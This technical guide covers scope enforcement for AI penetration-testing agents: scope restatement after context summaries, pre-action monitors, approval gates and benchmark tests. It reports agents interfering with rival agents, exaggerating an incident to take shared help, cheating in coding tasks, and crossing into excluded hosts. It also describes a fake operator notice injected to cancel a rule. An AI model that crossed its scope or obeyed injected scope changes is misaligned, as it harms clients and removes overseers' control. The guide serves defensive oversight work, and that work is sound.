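| Competitive | Listed, effect not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
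| Competitive | Listed, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The first row covers four combinations, each with 52 episodes per model. When the models competed, stating the effect led to a clear increase in interference in all three. Competition alone had a statistically clear effect only for Sonnet 4.5.

A harness could use this result by showing the shop's subagent only the shop's hosts. That would probably help less in a penetration test than in the study, because a scan can reveal `billing.example.com` again. The finding of zero interference when the action is unlisted also has limits. GLM-5 returned no text in 28–35% of calls in two of the unlisted conditions, and in a smaller run in another simulation it interfered in one of ten episodes even though the action wasn't listed. Kanchi established by simulation that the agent that started behind had a workable alternative to interfering, but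 that agent never finished its own release in any of 1,247 episodes. The study therefore can't show how often agents interfere when they have an alternative they can carry out.

Kanchi tested enforcement in that other simulation, where two security analysts each have an incident to resolve and compete for the same help. Both can finish on time without interfering. A monitor read the written assignments and refused any action on the other agent's incident, while the accounts kept their broad permissions. Each model ran 40 episodes with the monitor and 40 without:

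| | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with interference, no monitor | 3 | 27 | 24 |
| Episodes with interference, monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other agent missed its deadline, no monitor | 0 | 15 | 14 |
| Other agent missed its deadline, monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor was bound to reduce interference to zero because it blocks exactly the actions that Kanchi counts. The count also omits blocked attempts, which are still scope violations. How often the agents met their deadlines is better evidence that enforcement helped. With the monitor, both agents finished on time in all 40 episodes for every model, compared with 16 episodes for Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek without it.

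Kanchi also tried replacing the monitor with a smaller model acting as a judge. The model let no interference through and wrongly blocked nothing under the study's main definition, but each check took about 0.8 seconds. The ordinary program is faster and more predictable for checking against a written list of hosts.

The study is a single-author preprint that ran only two agents at a time in simulated workplaces, and none of the agents was trying to break into anything. Crashes destroyed the partial logs of 50 Sonnet 4.5 episodes, so the study may slightly understate how often interference occurred without enforcement. The results support checking assignments outside the model, but they don't show how often a penetration-testing agent would attack an excluded host.

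Some harm remained because agents could cause it within their assignments. An agent could exaggerate the severity of its own incident and take the help that the other agent needed. In one episode under the judge, this made the other agent miss its deadline. Similarly, if the shop and billing share a database, the shop's subagent could take billing offline with a burst of slow but permitted searches on the shop. A rate limit on the shop would reduce that risk, but the client has to mention the shared database before anyone can choose the right limit.

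## Restate the scope during a long session

A gateway can block the shop's subagent from reaching billing, but the subagent still plans its next step from the text in its context. After several hundred steps, the scope may be far back in that text or missing from it. Restatement puts it in again, which helps with some problems and not others:

| Problem | Effect of restating the scope |
|---|---|
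| A context summary left out the billing exclusion | The agent can read it again |
| The exclusion is still there, but 100,000 tokens of scan results follow it | The agent gets a copy close to its next action |
| The agent reads the exclusion and tries billing anyway | Little or none |
| The restated copy is out of date or badly paraphrased | The agent reads the mistake again and again |

### After a context summary

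The evidence is strongest for restating the scope after the harness summarizes the conversation. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave agents a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then some routine work, then a request that would break the rule. Seven models never broke the rule while it was in their context. After the harness replaced the conversation with a short summary, they broke it in 30% of episodes. When the harness added the rule's exact wording after the summary, which took about 47 tokens, violations fell back to zero.

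Chen also compared summaries that differed only in whether they contained the rule. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary omitted it, and never when the summary included it. Summaries increased violations most for arbitrary company policies, by 50 percentage points. A scope rule such as "Leave billing alone" is a policy of this kind. The increase was only 6 points for acts such as disclosing customer data, which models often refuse anyway.

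These sessions were much shorter than a penetration test. Even Chen's long-context comparison had only 5,900 tokens, and each episode ended with a single tool call.

Restatement helped less in the longer sessions that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, was instructed to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told to. It deleted nothing before its context reached 100,000 tokens. The harness then summarised the context and told the agent to continue, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. When the message to continue also restated the instruction, it deleted emails in 13.

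In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. An agent that resumes from such a summary reads a correct rule next to a plan that breaks it, which may explain some of the 13. A penetration-testing agent would have the same problem if its summary ended with "next: try the shop's password on billing". The harness can compare the host names in each summary with the compiled scope and request a new summary if the plan includes an excluded host.

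A summarising model can drop restrictions even when told to keep them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction in a coding task with three rules against cheating. Averaged over the models, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, because each summary built on the one before. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 rules on average, while Claude Opus 4.6's omitted only 0.51. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 36.8% of the users' instructions about what to leave alone, but only 6.2% of those about what to build. An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but an exclusion may exist only in the conversation.

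The harness itself should therefore append the scope to every summary. Wang and colleagues tested a similar method, in which a small model copied users' restrictions into a separate list and the harness added the list to the summary. The main model then chose between two actions, one of which broke a restriction. It chose correctly 93–96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it. The small model missed 5–10% of the restrictions, but a harness with a scope file doesn't need to extract them from a conversation. The main model chose immediately after reading the list, so the test didn't measure how long the effect lasts.

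Some harnesses never summarise the system message, which holds the operator's instructions at the start of the context. In Chen's comparison of three models, summaries caused no extra violations of rules in the system message. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from a user and by 33 when it came from tool output. An agent that opens the scope file with a tool gets the scope as tool output, so the operator should also put the scope in the system message.

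### When the scope is far back in the context

Models also use information less reliably as their context grows. *Slipstream*, a 2026 paper on checking summaries, cites earlier work that found accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% even when all the relevant information was still present. It is less clear how much a reminder helps.

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave twelve models eight formatting rules, then had them debug a web application for 5 to 25 turns. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as a session goes on but keep following requirements, and recommends restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every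 10 for Mistral.

Those intervals are a poor basis for a schedule. Gamage did not test restatement, so the claim that it restores compliance is a prediction. The intervals also mark when compliance falls to half, and no client would accept an agent that leaves billing alone only half the time. Qwen's interval comes from runs with only three tools. With 20 more tool descriptions in its context, Qwen was already using bullet points in 90% of its responses at turn 5.

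The general claim about prohibitions also rests mostly on models breaking a ban on bullet points. Mistral began to use forbidden code blocks too, but in the four models with detailed results, compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed above 85%. Formatting habits are also weak evidence of how a model will decide whether to attack a server.

Gamage also found that the amount of text in the context predicted failures, while the number of turns had no clear effect of its own. One port scan can add as much text as dozens of short requests, so a harness that restates the scope at intervals should set those intervals by tokens rather than turns.

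*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested reminders, but only in short conversations. Three small or older models played customers of a shop or an airline, and the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. They measured how far each model's output differed from what GPT-4.1 would have written. The reminders reduced this difference by 6–12% on average, and scores from a judge model rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. Some models began to drift again afterwards. In a separate writing task, the estimated long-run difference for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. None of these tests involved a prohibited action, so they support reminders only in a general way.

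Clear wording at the start may last longer than these results suggest. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated share portfolio while news articles and emails pushed them towards a different goal. A stronger system prompt told the agent it had only one goal and should completely ignore the competing one. This reduced drift significantly in all four models. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed almost entirely on its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, even though the researchers never repeated the prompt. The models date from 2024 and the task was trading, but the result supports writing "send nothing to billing" instead of "focus on the shop".

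But in Anthropic's replays of its Mythos 5 incident, the evidence closest to intrusion, a reminder of the scope lost much of its effect within three turns. If other models behave the same way, a reminder every 20 steps would have little effect on most of the steps in between.

### When to restate

None of these experiments establishes the right interval for a penetration test, so it makes sense to tie most restatements to events:

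| When | What it helps with | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At each handoff | A subagent that starts with no scope in its context | No effect later in a long task |
| After each context summary | A summary that dropped or reworded an exclusion | No effect between summaries |
| When a new host appears | A host name the agent hasn't seen before | A scan can return hundreds of hosts |
| After a refused request | An agent that has lost track of its limits | The agent has already committed a scope violation |
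| After a fixed number of tokens | A scope that is far back in the context | The interval is a guess, and most copies may be unnecessary |

The handoff contract already covers the start of each task. After a summary, the harness can check whether the exact scope text is still in the context and add it if it is missing. Chen's method includes a similar check at every step.

A new host calls for a much shorter message. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding tool that inserts brief reminders just before the decision they concern, because repeating the whole system prompt every few turns wastes tokens. For a penetration test, the harness can look up the new host in the compiled scope and add the answer to the tool's output:

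```text
invoices.example.com: OUT OF SCOPE (alias of billing.example.com). Send nothing.
```

The agent then doesn't have to apply the wildcard and the exclusion itself. If a scan returns 300 hosts, the harness can mark each one as in or out of scope without repeating the rules.

In OpenDev's early experiments, agents complied noticeably better when reminders appeared as user messages instead of system messages. OpenDev also limits some reminders and, if the agent keeps ignoring one, lets the agent's decision stand. That may be fine for a suggestion to run tests, but not for a client's exclusion. Ignoring a scope reminder should trigger the stopping conditions in the agent's handoff contract.

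*The Compliance Trap* (2026), a study of how agents use stored memories, gives some support for waiting until something goes wrong before restating the scope. Supplying a memory after a failed first attempt at a web task worked better than supplying it every time. But some of those memories were misleading, so supplying fewer of them had a benefit that wouldn't apply to a correct scope. A refused request is still a good time to restate the clause the agent tried to break.

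*Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a separate model, run at the first step and then at a fixed interval, to decide whether to write a reminder. This could save tokens, but it would let a model decide whether the agent needs a reminder about billing. *OPRD* (2026), on reminders for coding agents, is stricter. It requires a reminder's trigger to be observable and does not allow its text to add a requirement to the task. A new host name or a refused request is an observable trigger, but "the agent seems distracted" would not be.

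### What to insert, and who inserts it

An agent may never open a scope file, even if the operator tells it to consult the file when in doubt. In one run described in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent had four relevant notes, working tools to read them and instructions to use them, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. In another run, the harness inserted an index of the notes into the context, and the agent opened all three listed entries within seconds. Two runs are a tiny sample, but the harness can insert the scope into the context so that the agent doesn't have to remember that the file exists.

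If the agent writes the reminder itself, it could leave out the exclusion, as an orchestrator can in a handoff, and repeating the reminder every 20 steps would reinforce the mistake. Each time, the harness should check the scope file's hash and then copy the text directly from the file.

For a subagent, the right source is its handoff contract. The client's file allows every subdomain except billing, so restating the whole file to the shop's subagent would suggest that it may test the API as well. Its reminder could look like this:

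```text
SCOPE for shop-subagent, from EX-2026-014 version 3, sha256 b1946ac9...
Allowed:       shop.example.com, GET and HEAD, port 443
Excluded:      billing.example.com. Send nothing to it.
Requests left: 1850 of 3000
Ends:          2026-11-03 17:00 UTC
```

The number of requests left comes from the harness's own counter, because a summary may contain an old figure.

The orchestrator should get the full file after a summary, because it assigns work across the whole engagement. Between summaries, it needs only the clauses that bear on its current task, plus every exclusion. Leaving out exclusions that seem irrelevant is risky, because an agent working on the shop may reach billing in a way nobody expected.

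Reminders should name billing without describing what the agent could gain there, because Kanchi's agents interfered more often when the harness stated the payoff.

When the client changes the scope, old copies stay in the agent's context. If version 4 removes the shop, the agent could have a dozen messages allowing the shop and one forbidding it. The new text should state that it replaces version 3, and the harness should delete the old copies if it can. After a large change, it is simpler to start a new context with only version 4.

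The agent may also read a message on a web page that claims to change the scope. In a similar test, Chen added a fake operator notice that cancelled a correctly restated rule. Violations rose from zero to 17%, and adding a note that only the operator could change the rule lowered the rate only to 10%. The harness should therefore accept scope changes only from the scope file, however official a message looks.

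### What restatement costs

Suppose the scope takes 600 tokens and the harness restates it every 20 steps in a 1,000-step session. The harness inserts the scope 50 times, which adds 30,000 tokens. If each step also adds 500 tokens of commands and results, the copies make up about 6% of the text.

The 30,000 tokens count each copy once, but the harness sends the model its whole context at every step. If the copies go in just before steps 20, 40 and so on up to 1,000, the model reads the first copy 981 times, the second 961 times and the last once. That makes 24,550 readings if every copy stays in the context. The total is much lower if the harness removes old copies:

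| What happens to old copies | Readings of a copy | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| They all stay in the context | 24,550 | 14.7 million |
| A summary every 200 steps removes them | 4,550 | 2.7 million |
| Each new copy replaces the last | 981 | 589,000 |

Replacing copies can raise the bill, even though it looks like the cheapest option. Many providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, as long as the text before it hasn't changed. Deleting an old copy means the provider has to process everything after it again. If all the copies stay, most of the 14.7 million tokens would qualify for the lower price.

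*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that repeating the system prompt reduced drift in Llama 2 but took up a substantial part of the context window. The space matters less with today's larger windows.

A schedule based on events uses even fewer tokens. In a session with five summaries and 40 new hosts, the harness would insert the full 600-token scope for each summary and a 30-token line for each new host. That adds 3,000 + 1,200 = 4,200 tokens, about a seventh of the 30,000. An operator who also wants a regular reminder could repeat only the exclusions. If those take 60 tokens, 50 copies add another 3,000.

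Operators can also reduce the number of summaries by triggering them later. In Salle and colleagues' runs, GPT models summarised their context 15 to 28 times on average when the harness triggered a summary at 160,000 tokens. At 380,000 tokens, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 did so at most twice on average. Task scores for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were similar at both settings. With a later trigger, there are fewer summaries that could drop an exclusion, but more text builds up in the context after the exclusion. If the harness restores the scope after every summary, operators can choose the trigger based on cost and the quality of the work.

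### If the agent departs from the scope anyway

Some agents break rules that are still in their context. In Salle and colleagues' coding task, the agents that cheated began before the first summary, when all three rules were still available to them. Caldwell and colleagues' agents also broke scopes that they had received in full. Restating the rule is unlikely to help in such cases.

By then the context may also contain the agent's reasons for ignoring the scope and a plan that depends on doing so. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that continuing a conversation after the model had gotten lost was ineffective. They advise users to start a new conversation with all the instructions in one place. They suggest that the model can gather those instructions, which is convenient for ordinary users but unsafe when those instructions include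 a scope.

If repeated refusals end a session and the operator decides to continue, a new agent can start with the handoff contract and the evidence for any findings so far. It shouldn't get the old agent's summary or plan, because either could lead it back to billing.

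## Check each action before it runs

Reminders may make an agent less likely to propose a request to billing, but some agents will propose one anyway. A pre-action check compares each proposed action with the scope before it runs, so a forbidden request never leaves the tester's network. *Agentic Security* calls a scope instruction in a prompt "a request rather than a control". The instruction can fail because a model's output varies by chance, the context fills up, or text on a target's page contradicts it. None of these problems affects a check that an ordinary program runs.

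The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* from OWASP, a non-profit known for its web security guidance, requires platforms to validate the scope before each action and to enforce the list of permitted actions outside the model. The standard is at version 0.1.0, and OWASP still classes it as an incubator project.

### From proposal to record

Suppose the shop's subagent asks the harness's web tool for a page on Tuesday morning. The harness goes through six steps:

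1. It logs the proposal, with the agent's identity and the time from its own clock.
2. It extracts the method, host and port from the request it is about to send, and looks up the host's address.
3. It confirms that the subagent's handoff contract refers to the current version of the scope file.
4. It evaluates the contract's five conditions and the start and end times.
5. If everything holds, it adds the request to the count and sends it to the address it has just checked. Otherwise it sends nothing.
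6. It logs the decision, the scope file's version and the reason for any refusal.

Because the harness logs the proposal first, a crash halfway through still leaves a record of what the agent tried to do. *Agentic Security*, whose authors run their own testing platform, uses the same order. Its procedure checks the target before the budget or the tool's other arguments, so no later step runs for a host outside the scope.

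In step 2, the harness should ignore the agent's description of the request, because a call labelled "check the shop's status" may contain a web address on another host. In an individual draft posted with the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, the method and target come only from what the checking program will execute.

One tool call can also produce many requests, and David and colleagues' monitor checks each one separately. A scanner that tries 500 pages triggers 500 checks, and a redirect triggers a new check starting at step 1.

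Checking each concrete request from the scanner is more complicated than approving the scanner once and letting it run, but much easier than predicting whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. David and colleagues show that no program can make that prediction for every possible tool. A tool could run some other program and attempt the action only if that program finishes, so predicting its behaviour would mean solving the halting problem, which is impossible in general.

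The harness can save work by caching some of its decisions. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks what coding agents do, stores its decisions and reuses them for the rest of the run. In a penetration test, the right decision can change during the run, which is the reason *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) gives for deciding again at every access. Until the scope file changes, the harness can reuse its finding that `shop.example.com` matches the wildcard. It has to check the time and the request count before every action, and the address whenever the DNS answer expires.

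The log entry for a refused request could look like this:

```json
{"entry": 412,
 "time": "2026-11-03T10:14:07Z",
 "agent": "shop-subagent",
 "method": "GET", "host": "billing.example.com", "port": 443,
 "scope": "EX-2026-014 version 3", "sha256": "b1946ac9...",
 "decision": "refused",
 "reason": "exclude.hosts: billing.example.com"}
```

If the client later disputes a request, the scope file version in the log entry helps explain why the request was allowed. Suppose the client removes the shop from the scope at 11:00, replacing version 3 of the file with version 4, and the log shows that the check allowed a request to the shop at 11:05. If the entry lists version 3, the harness was still using the old file. If it lists version 4, the new file or the check contains a mistake.

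OWASP also requires platforms to chain log entries with hashes. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute all the later ones. A second requirement is to keep the log separate from the environment where the agent runs.

### What a refusal tells the agent

If the harness returned nothing after a refusal, the subagent might conclude that billing was offline and put that in its report. *Kairos* (2026), a design for checking agents' inputs and outputs, requires the monitor to tell the agent about a refusal so that the agent doesn't continue as if the action had happened.

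The message also has to look different from anything a target could send. Web servers use the code 403 to deny access. When the shop returns a 403, the subagent has learned something about the shop. If the harness used the same code for its own refusals, the subagent could report that billing has good access control when no request ever reached it. A clearer message would be:

```text
NOT SENT by the harness: GET https://billing.example.com/login
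Reason:   billing.example.com is excluded (EX-2026-014 version 3).
          The exclusion covers every route to this host.
Next:     Continue with shop.example.com. List billing under not_tested.
Refusals: 1 of 3
```

The line about routes is there because coding agents often work differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that blocks risky actions while Claude looks for another route. That's reasonable if the agent is tidying a folder and has proposed a dangerous command to do it. But if the client has excluded billing, the agent shouldn't try to reach it by any route.

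Other refusals call for other responses, so the harness should give each kind its own code:

| Reason for the refusal | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The host is outside the scope | Leave it alone and continue elsewhere |
| The scope doesn't permit the method | Report what it couldn't test, such as a login form |
| The request budget is used up | Return its findings |
| The contract has expired, or a new scope file has replaced the old one | Stop |

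*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) likewise returns structured feedback so that the agent can recover from a blocked call. There is some evidence that checks needn't make agents less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small programs to check agents' actions before they ran, in tasks that involved no hacking, and the agents completed more tasks and broke fewer rules. This result may not hold for penetration tests, where the refused action is sometimes the only way to reach the goal.

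### When to wait for a person

The harness can also hold a request until somebody approves or rejects it. *Kairos* lets some changes go ahead in a staging area and discards them if they are rejected. This works for files on the tester's own machine, but nobody can take back a request that has reached the client's server, so the harness has to hold it until it is approved.

| Situation | Who decides |
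|---|---|
| A new host may belong to another company | The scope's owner |
| A permitted action can't be undone | The client's contact |
| The agent finds signs of a real break-in | The client's contact |
| An agent reaches its limit of refusals | The operator |

OWASP's first tier requires a human decision when the scope is uncertain, an action is irreversible or a finding is unexpected. In most of these cases, the other agents can keep working while the request waits for a decision. If there are signs of a real break-in, the whole test should pause, because more test traffic could make the intruder's traces harder to find.

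The person needs to see the exact request, the clause that raised the doubt and the evidence about the host. If nobody answers by a deadline, the harness should refuse the request. OWASP requires a timeout with a safe default, which matters most for an agent working overnight.

An approval should cover one action. In *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, the monitor uses up the approval before the tool runs, so the agent can't use it twice. The monitor can verify only that an approval exists, not that the reviewer judged correctly. A one-off approval isn't enough to add a host to the scope. The owner has to make that change, which goes into version 4 of the file.

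Too many questions would make the arrangement useless. If the harness held even 1% of the 10,000 requests in the running example, someone would have to answer 100 questions in five days. The harness can reduce that number by asking once per host and leaving clear cases to the written rule. The operator can also decide in advance which actions should prompt a question. For example, Claude Code users can list commands that always need a person's approval. Claude Code also eventually asks the user if an agent keeps trying blocked actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

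### Where to put the check

The harness can check a request in the tool the agent calls, in a proxy that forwards web traffic, or at the edge of the network. A tool wrapper is code that receives each call before the tool does.

| What the check can see | Tool wrapper | Web proxy | Network rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host name | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Address and port | If it looks up the name | Yes | Yes |
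| Method and path of an encrypted request | Yes | Only if it decrypts the traffic | No |
| Which agent sent the request | Yes | If the request carries a credential | Only if each agent has its own address |
| Traffic from a program the agent starts | Only the command | If the traffic goes through the proxy | Yes |

Encryption explains most of the differences. With HTTPS, the agent's software encrypts each request before it leaves the machine, so a network rule can match the shop's address and port 443 but not the request method. The rule can block all traffic to that address, but it can't limit the agent to GET and HEAD requests.

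A proxy can read the method of an encrypted request if the operator sets it up to decrypt traffic. The agent's machine encrypts its traffic for the proxy, which reads the request, checks it and opens a second encrypted connection to the shop. David and colleagues accept such a proxy, a tool wrapper or a similar point before encryption as places to enforce their web contract. Checks in the operating system's kernel can control files, programs and network addresses, but on their own they don't reveal the method of an encrypted request.

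How much information a wrapper gets about an action depends on the tool. *Tether* (2026), a system for monitoring agents, gives the example of a rule against uploading any file copied from a list of servers. The monitor can apply this rule to each operation if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files. But if the agent has only a general command line, the monitor receives each action as a string of text and can apply the rule only approximately. For web requests, a tool with separate fields for the method and the address avoids this problem.

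Penetration testers need the command line, though, because many of their tools run there. *AgentBouncer* therefore checks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or a connection. It can block one call and let the program continue. This suits the running example's ban on local files, since a web proxy can't detect access to them.

The placements work best together. The network rule lets the agents' machines connect only to the proxy, the proxy applies the contract to each web request, and the wrapper gives the agent an early refusal with a clear explanation. The wrapper and the proxy should use the same compiled contract, because two copies of the rules would eventually differ.

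Escape's *AI Pentesting Scope*, the documentation of a commercial testing service, describes a similar combination. A proxy blocks out-of-scope requests from the agents' browser and from the code they run. The agents also consult the same rules when they choose where to go and what to attack, and their prompts include the scope. Customers can block a path for all methods or for one, such as POST on a billing page. New profiles start with a few restrictions, including one on logout pages to keep agents from ending their own sessions.

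Escape's recommended mode starts from the customer's list but can add related systems, such as an API that the website calls. A client who has signed a fixed list of hosts would need the strict mode, which tests only the listed addresses. Even in strict mode, Escape lets pages load static files from common CDNs, using read-only methods. This is the vendor's description of its own product, and the page reports no tests, so it isn't evidence of how often the checks work.

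### The enforcement theorem

David and colleagues prove that a check of this kind keeps an agent within its contract, whatever the agent does. They define the monitor for a contract `C` as a function of the proposed event `e` and the history `τ` of admitted events:

```text
M_C(e, τ) = Allow(e)         if e meets all five conditions, given τ
            Deny(e, reason)  otherwise
```

Let `P` be everything the agents propose, in order, and let `Run_C(P)` be the part that the monitor admits. The theorem covers every finite sequence `P`:

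`Run_C(P) ⊨ C`

The symbol `⊨` means "satisfies". Each action in the admitted history met all five conditions when the monitor compared it with the actions before it.

The proof is by induction on the number of proposals. At the start the history is empty, so it contains no violation. When an agent proposes a new action, the history so far satisfies the contract by assumption. If the monitor refuses the action, the history doesn't change. If the monitor admits it, the action has met the five conditions when checked against that history, so the longer history also satisfies the contract. In the earlier example, the monitor admitted three of the five requests, and those three form a valid history.

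The proof holds regardless of why the agent proposed an action. The agent may have forgotten the exclusion, followed instructions hidden on a web page or decided that billing was worth the risk.

The length of the session doesn't matter either, because the 10,000th step of the proof is the same as the first. The monitor reads only the contract and the history of admitted actions, not the agent's context, so a summary that drops the billing exclusion doesn't affect it. An agent that relies on its instructions alone might have a 99.9% chance of respecting the scope at each step. If the steps were independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Real steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a small error rate matters in a long session.

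The check doesn't have to slow down as a session gets longer. If the monitor keeps a running total for each resource, each request takes one addition and one comparison per resource. Without running totals, the monitor would have to sum 9,999 earlier requests before allowing the 10,000th. Parsing the request and looking up the address take additional time.

The theorem has an important condition, which David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption. Every relevant action must pass through the monitor before it runs. In practice the operator has to establish three things:

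- The harness describes each action correctly, with the right host and method.
- Each action reaches the monitor first and can't run after a refusal.
- The harness declares every flow of information that the contract is supposed to control.

Lean has checked the theorem, but it can't check how a real harness is wired, and David and colleagues don't build or measure one. *From Intent to Execution Grant* also treats complete coverage as an assumption about the deployment. Coverage may need more attention in a long session, because an agent can install new tools. David and colleagues require any such tool to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions still go through the monitor.

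The guarantee also covers only what the contract expresses, and the contract doesn't include the start and end times. The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful test either. A monitor that refused every proposal would satisfy it, because an empty history breaks no rule. David and colleagues' monitor instead admits every proposal that meets the conditions, but it can't make the agent look for flaws. They leave it to future work to measure how useful an agent remains under a strict contract.

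### Reading a ticket and changing its owner

Checking some clauses takes more than a list of hosts. In Caldwell and colleagues' helpdesk task, an agent logged in as an ordinary analyst is allowed to try to read a restricted ticket but not to change its owner.

| Action | Host | Method | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request the restricted ticket as the analyst | The helpdesk | GET | Yes |
| Assign the ticket to the analyst | The helpdesk | GET | No |

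The client has asked for the first action as a test, though it may look suspicious because the analyst isn't supposed to see the ticket. If the helpdesk denies access, the agent has its finding and should stop. The second action changes the client's data. Both actions go to the same host and port, and in this application both use GET, so David and colleagues' web contract gives the same result for both.

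The client can solve part of the problem with a field for paths:

```yaml
exclude:
  hosts: ["billing.example.com"]
  paths: ["helpdesk.example.com/tickets/reassign*"]
```

This works if the client knows every path that can change a ticket's owner. Caldwell and colleagues had built their applications, so they were able to write a guide for each task that listed the forbidden operations, any exceptions and the clause behind each prohibition. A client's developers may have forgotten an old internal page, and finding such pages is one reason to hire a tester.

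The opposite approach allows only the paths that display tickets and refuses the rest. If those paths are read-only, the agent can't change a ticket through a forgotten page, but it can't examine the forgotten pages either. A compromise is to hold the first request to each unlisted path for review by a person, who can ask the developers what the path does.

Some applications state the operation in the request body. GraphQL, a common way to build APIs, often sends every request to the same address, so a rule about paths can't separate reading from writing. But by convention, a request that reads data is a "query" and one that changes data is a "mutation". Escape says it reads the body of each GraphQL request and blocks operations by name, such as `mutation.deleteUser`. The scope file for a helpdesk built this way could allow `query.ticket` and exclude `mutation.reassignTicket`, or exclude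 all mutations if the client wants no changes.

A model could instead read the client's sentence and judge each action against it. The *ScopeJudge* study (Caldwell et al., July 2026) found that such checks need the engagement's own scope, and that even with it they agree with expert testers less than the testers agree with one another.

The client may be able to avoid the question by providing a copy of the helpdesk with invented tickets. The agent could then reassign any ticket in the copy, and the scope file would need only two entries, one allowing the copy and one excluding the real helpdesk.

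## Test whether the scope held

After setting up the scope file, the handoff contract, the reminders and the pre-action check, the operator still has to test whether they work together. No published test covers all four together, but a few come close enough to help design one.

### ScopeBench

An agent that stays in scope can't get the hidden code, or flag, in any ScopeBench task, including the helpdesk one. Caldwell and colleagues gave eight models 30 tasks, each in three versions: without a scope, with the scope in a casual message, and with the scope in a formal brief. Each model tried each version of each task three times, for a total of 2,160 runs, 1,440 of them with a scope.

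They graded the scoped runs in two ways. First, a script checked whether the agent had submitted the right flag. The flag is unpredictable and lies across the boundary, so an agent that submitted it must have crossed. The script found 227 violations, but it can't detect an agent that crosses the boundary without getting the flag. They therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the logs of the remaining scoped runs. It had a guide to what each task forbids, had to cite the tool call that broke the scope, and wasn't told which model it was grading. It flagged another 331 runs, bringing the total to 558, or 39% of the scoped runs.

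In 46 of those 331 runs, the agent found the flag but did not submit it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents realise they had left the scope and then search for a permitted route until they ran out of turns. In the other 285, the agent crossed the boundary without finding the flag, for example because the forbidden server returned an error. Anyone who graded only the final answers would have missed the scope violations in all 331 runs.

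However, the judge flags too many runs. One expert checked 100 runs, 50 of them flagged, and agreed with 36 of the flags. The expert found no violations that the judge had missed. If the same share holds for all 331 flagged runs, about 240 were real violations, and the overall rate falls from 39% to about 32%. The last column below shows each model's rate after this correction.

| Model | Completed the task with no scope | Stayed in scope | Stayed in scope, corrected |
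|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8% | 42.8% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 55.0% | 60.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% | 66.9% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 75.6% | 83.5% |

Trinity has the highest scope adherence, at 86.7%, but it rarely completed a task even when nothing was off limits, so its score may reflect limited ability more than restraint. Opus 4.8 offers better evidence of restraint because it was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and stayed in scope twice as often.

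These rates are probably too high for ordinary work, where an agent can usually make progress without leaving the scope. Caldwell and colleagues therefore treat them as an upper bound. All the tasks involve web applications, and some models may have detected from the format that they were being tested. The runs were also short, limited to 100 tool calls and one hour each. By comparison, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into a simulated company network in a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Caldwell and colleagues never mention subagents, so their results aren't evidence about handoffs.

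### Casual and formal wording

The formal brief listed what was in and out of scope under separate headings, followed by rules of engagement. The casual message put the same restriction in a sentence or two. Pooled over the eight models, agents broke the casual scope 0.4 percentage points less often than the formal one, with a 95% interval from 5.0 points less to 4.2 points more. Opus 4.8 broke the casual version 11.1 points more often, and Qwen 7.8 points less often. With only 30 tasks, either difference could be chance.

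The comparison suggests that making the same prose sound more official wouldn't help much. Both versions were prose for a model to read, so the comparison doesn't test structured files, either as text in an agent's context or as input to a program that blocks requests.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

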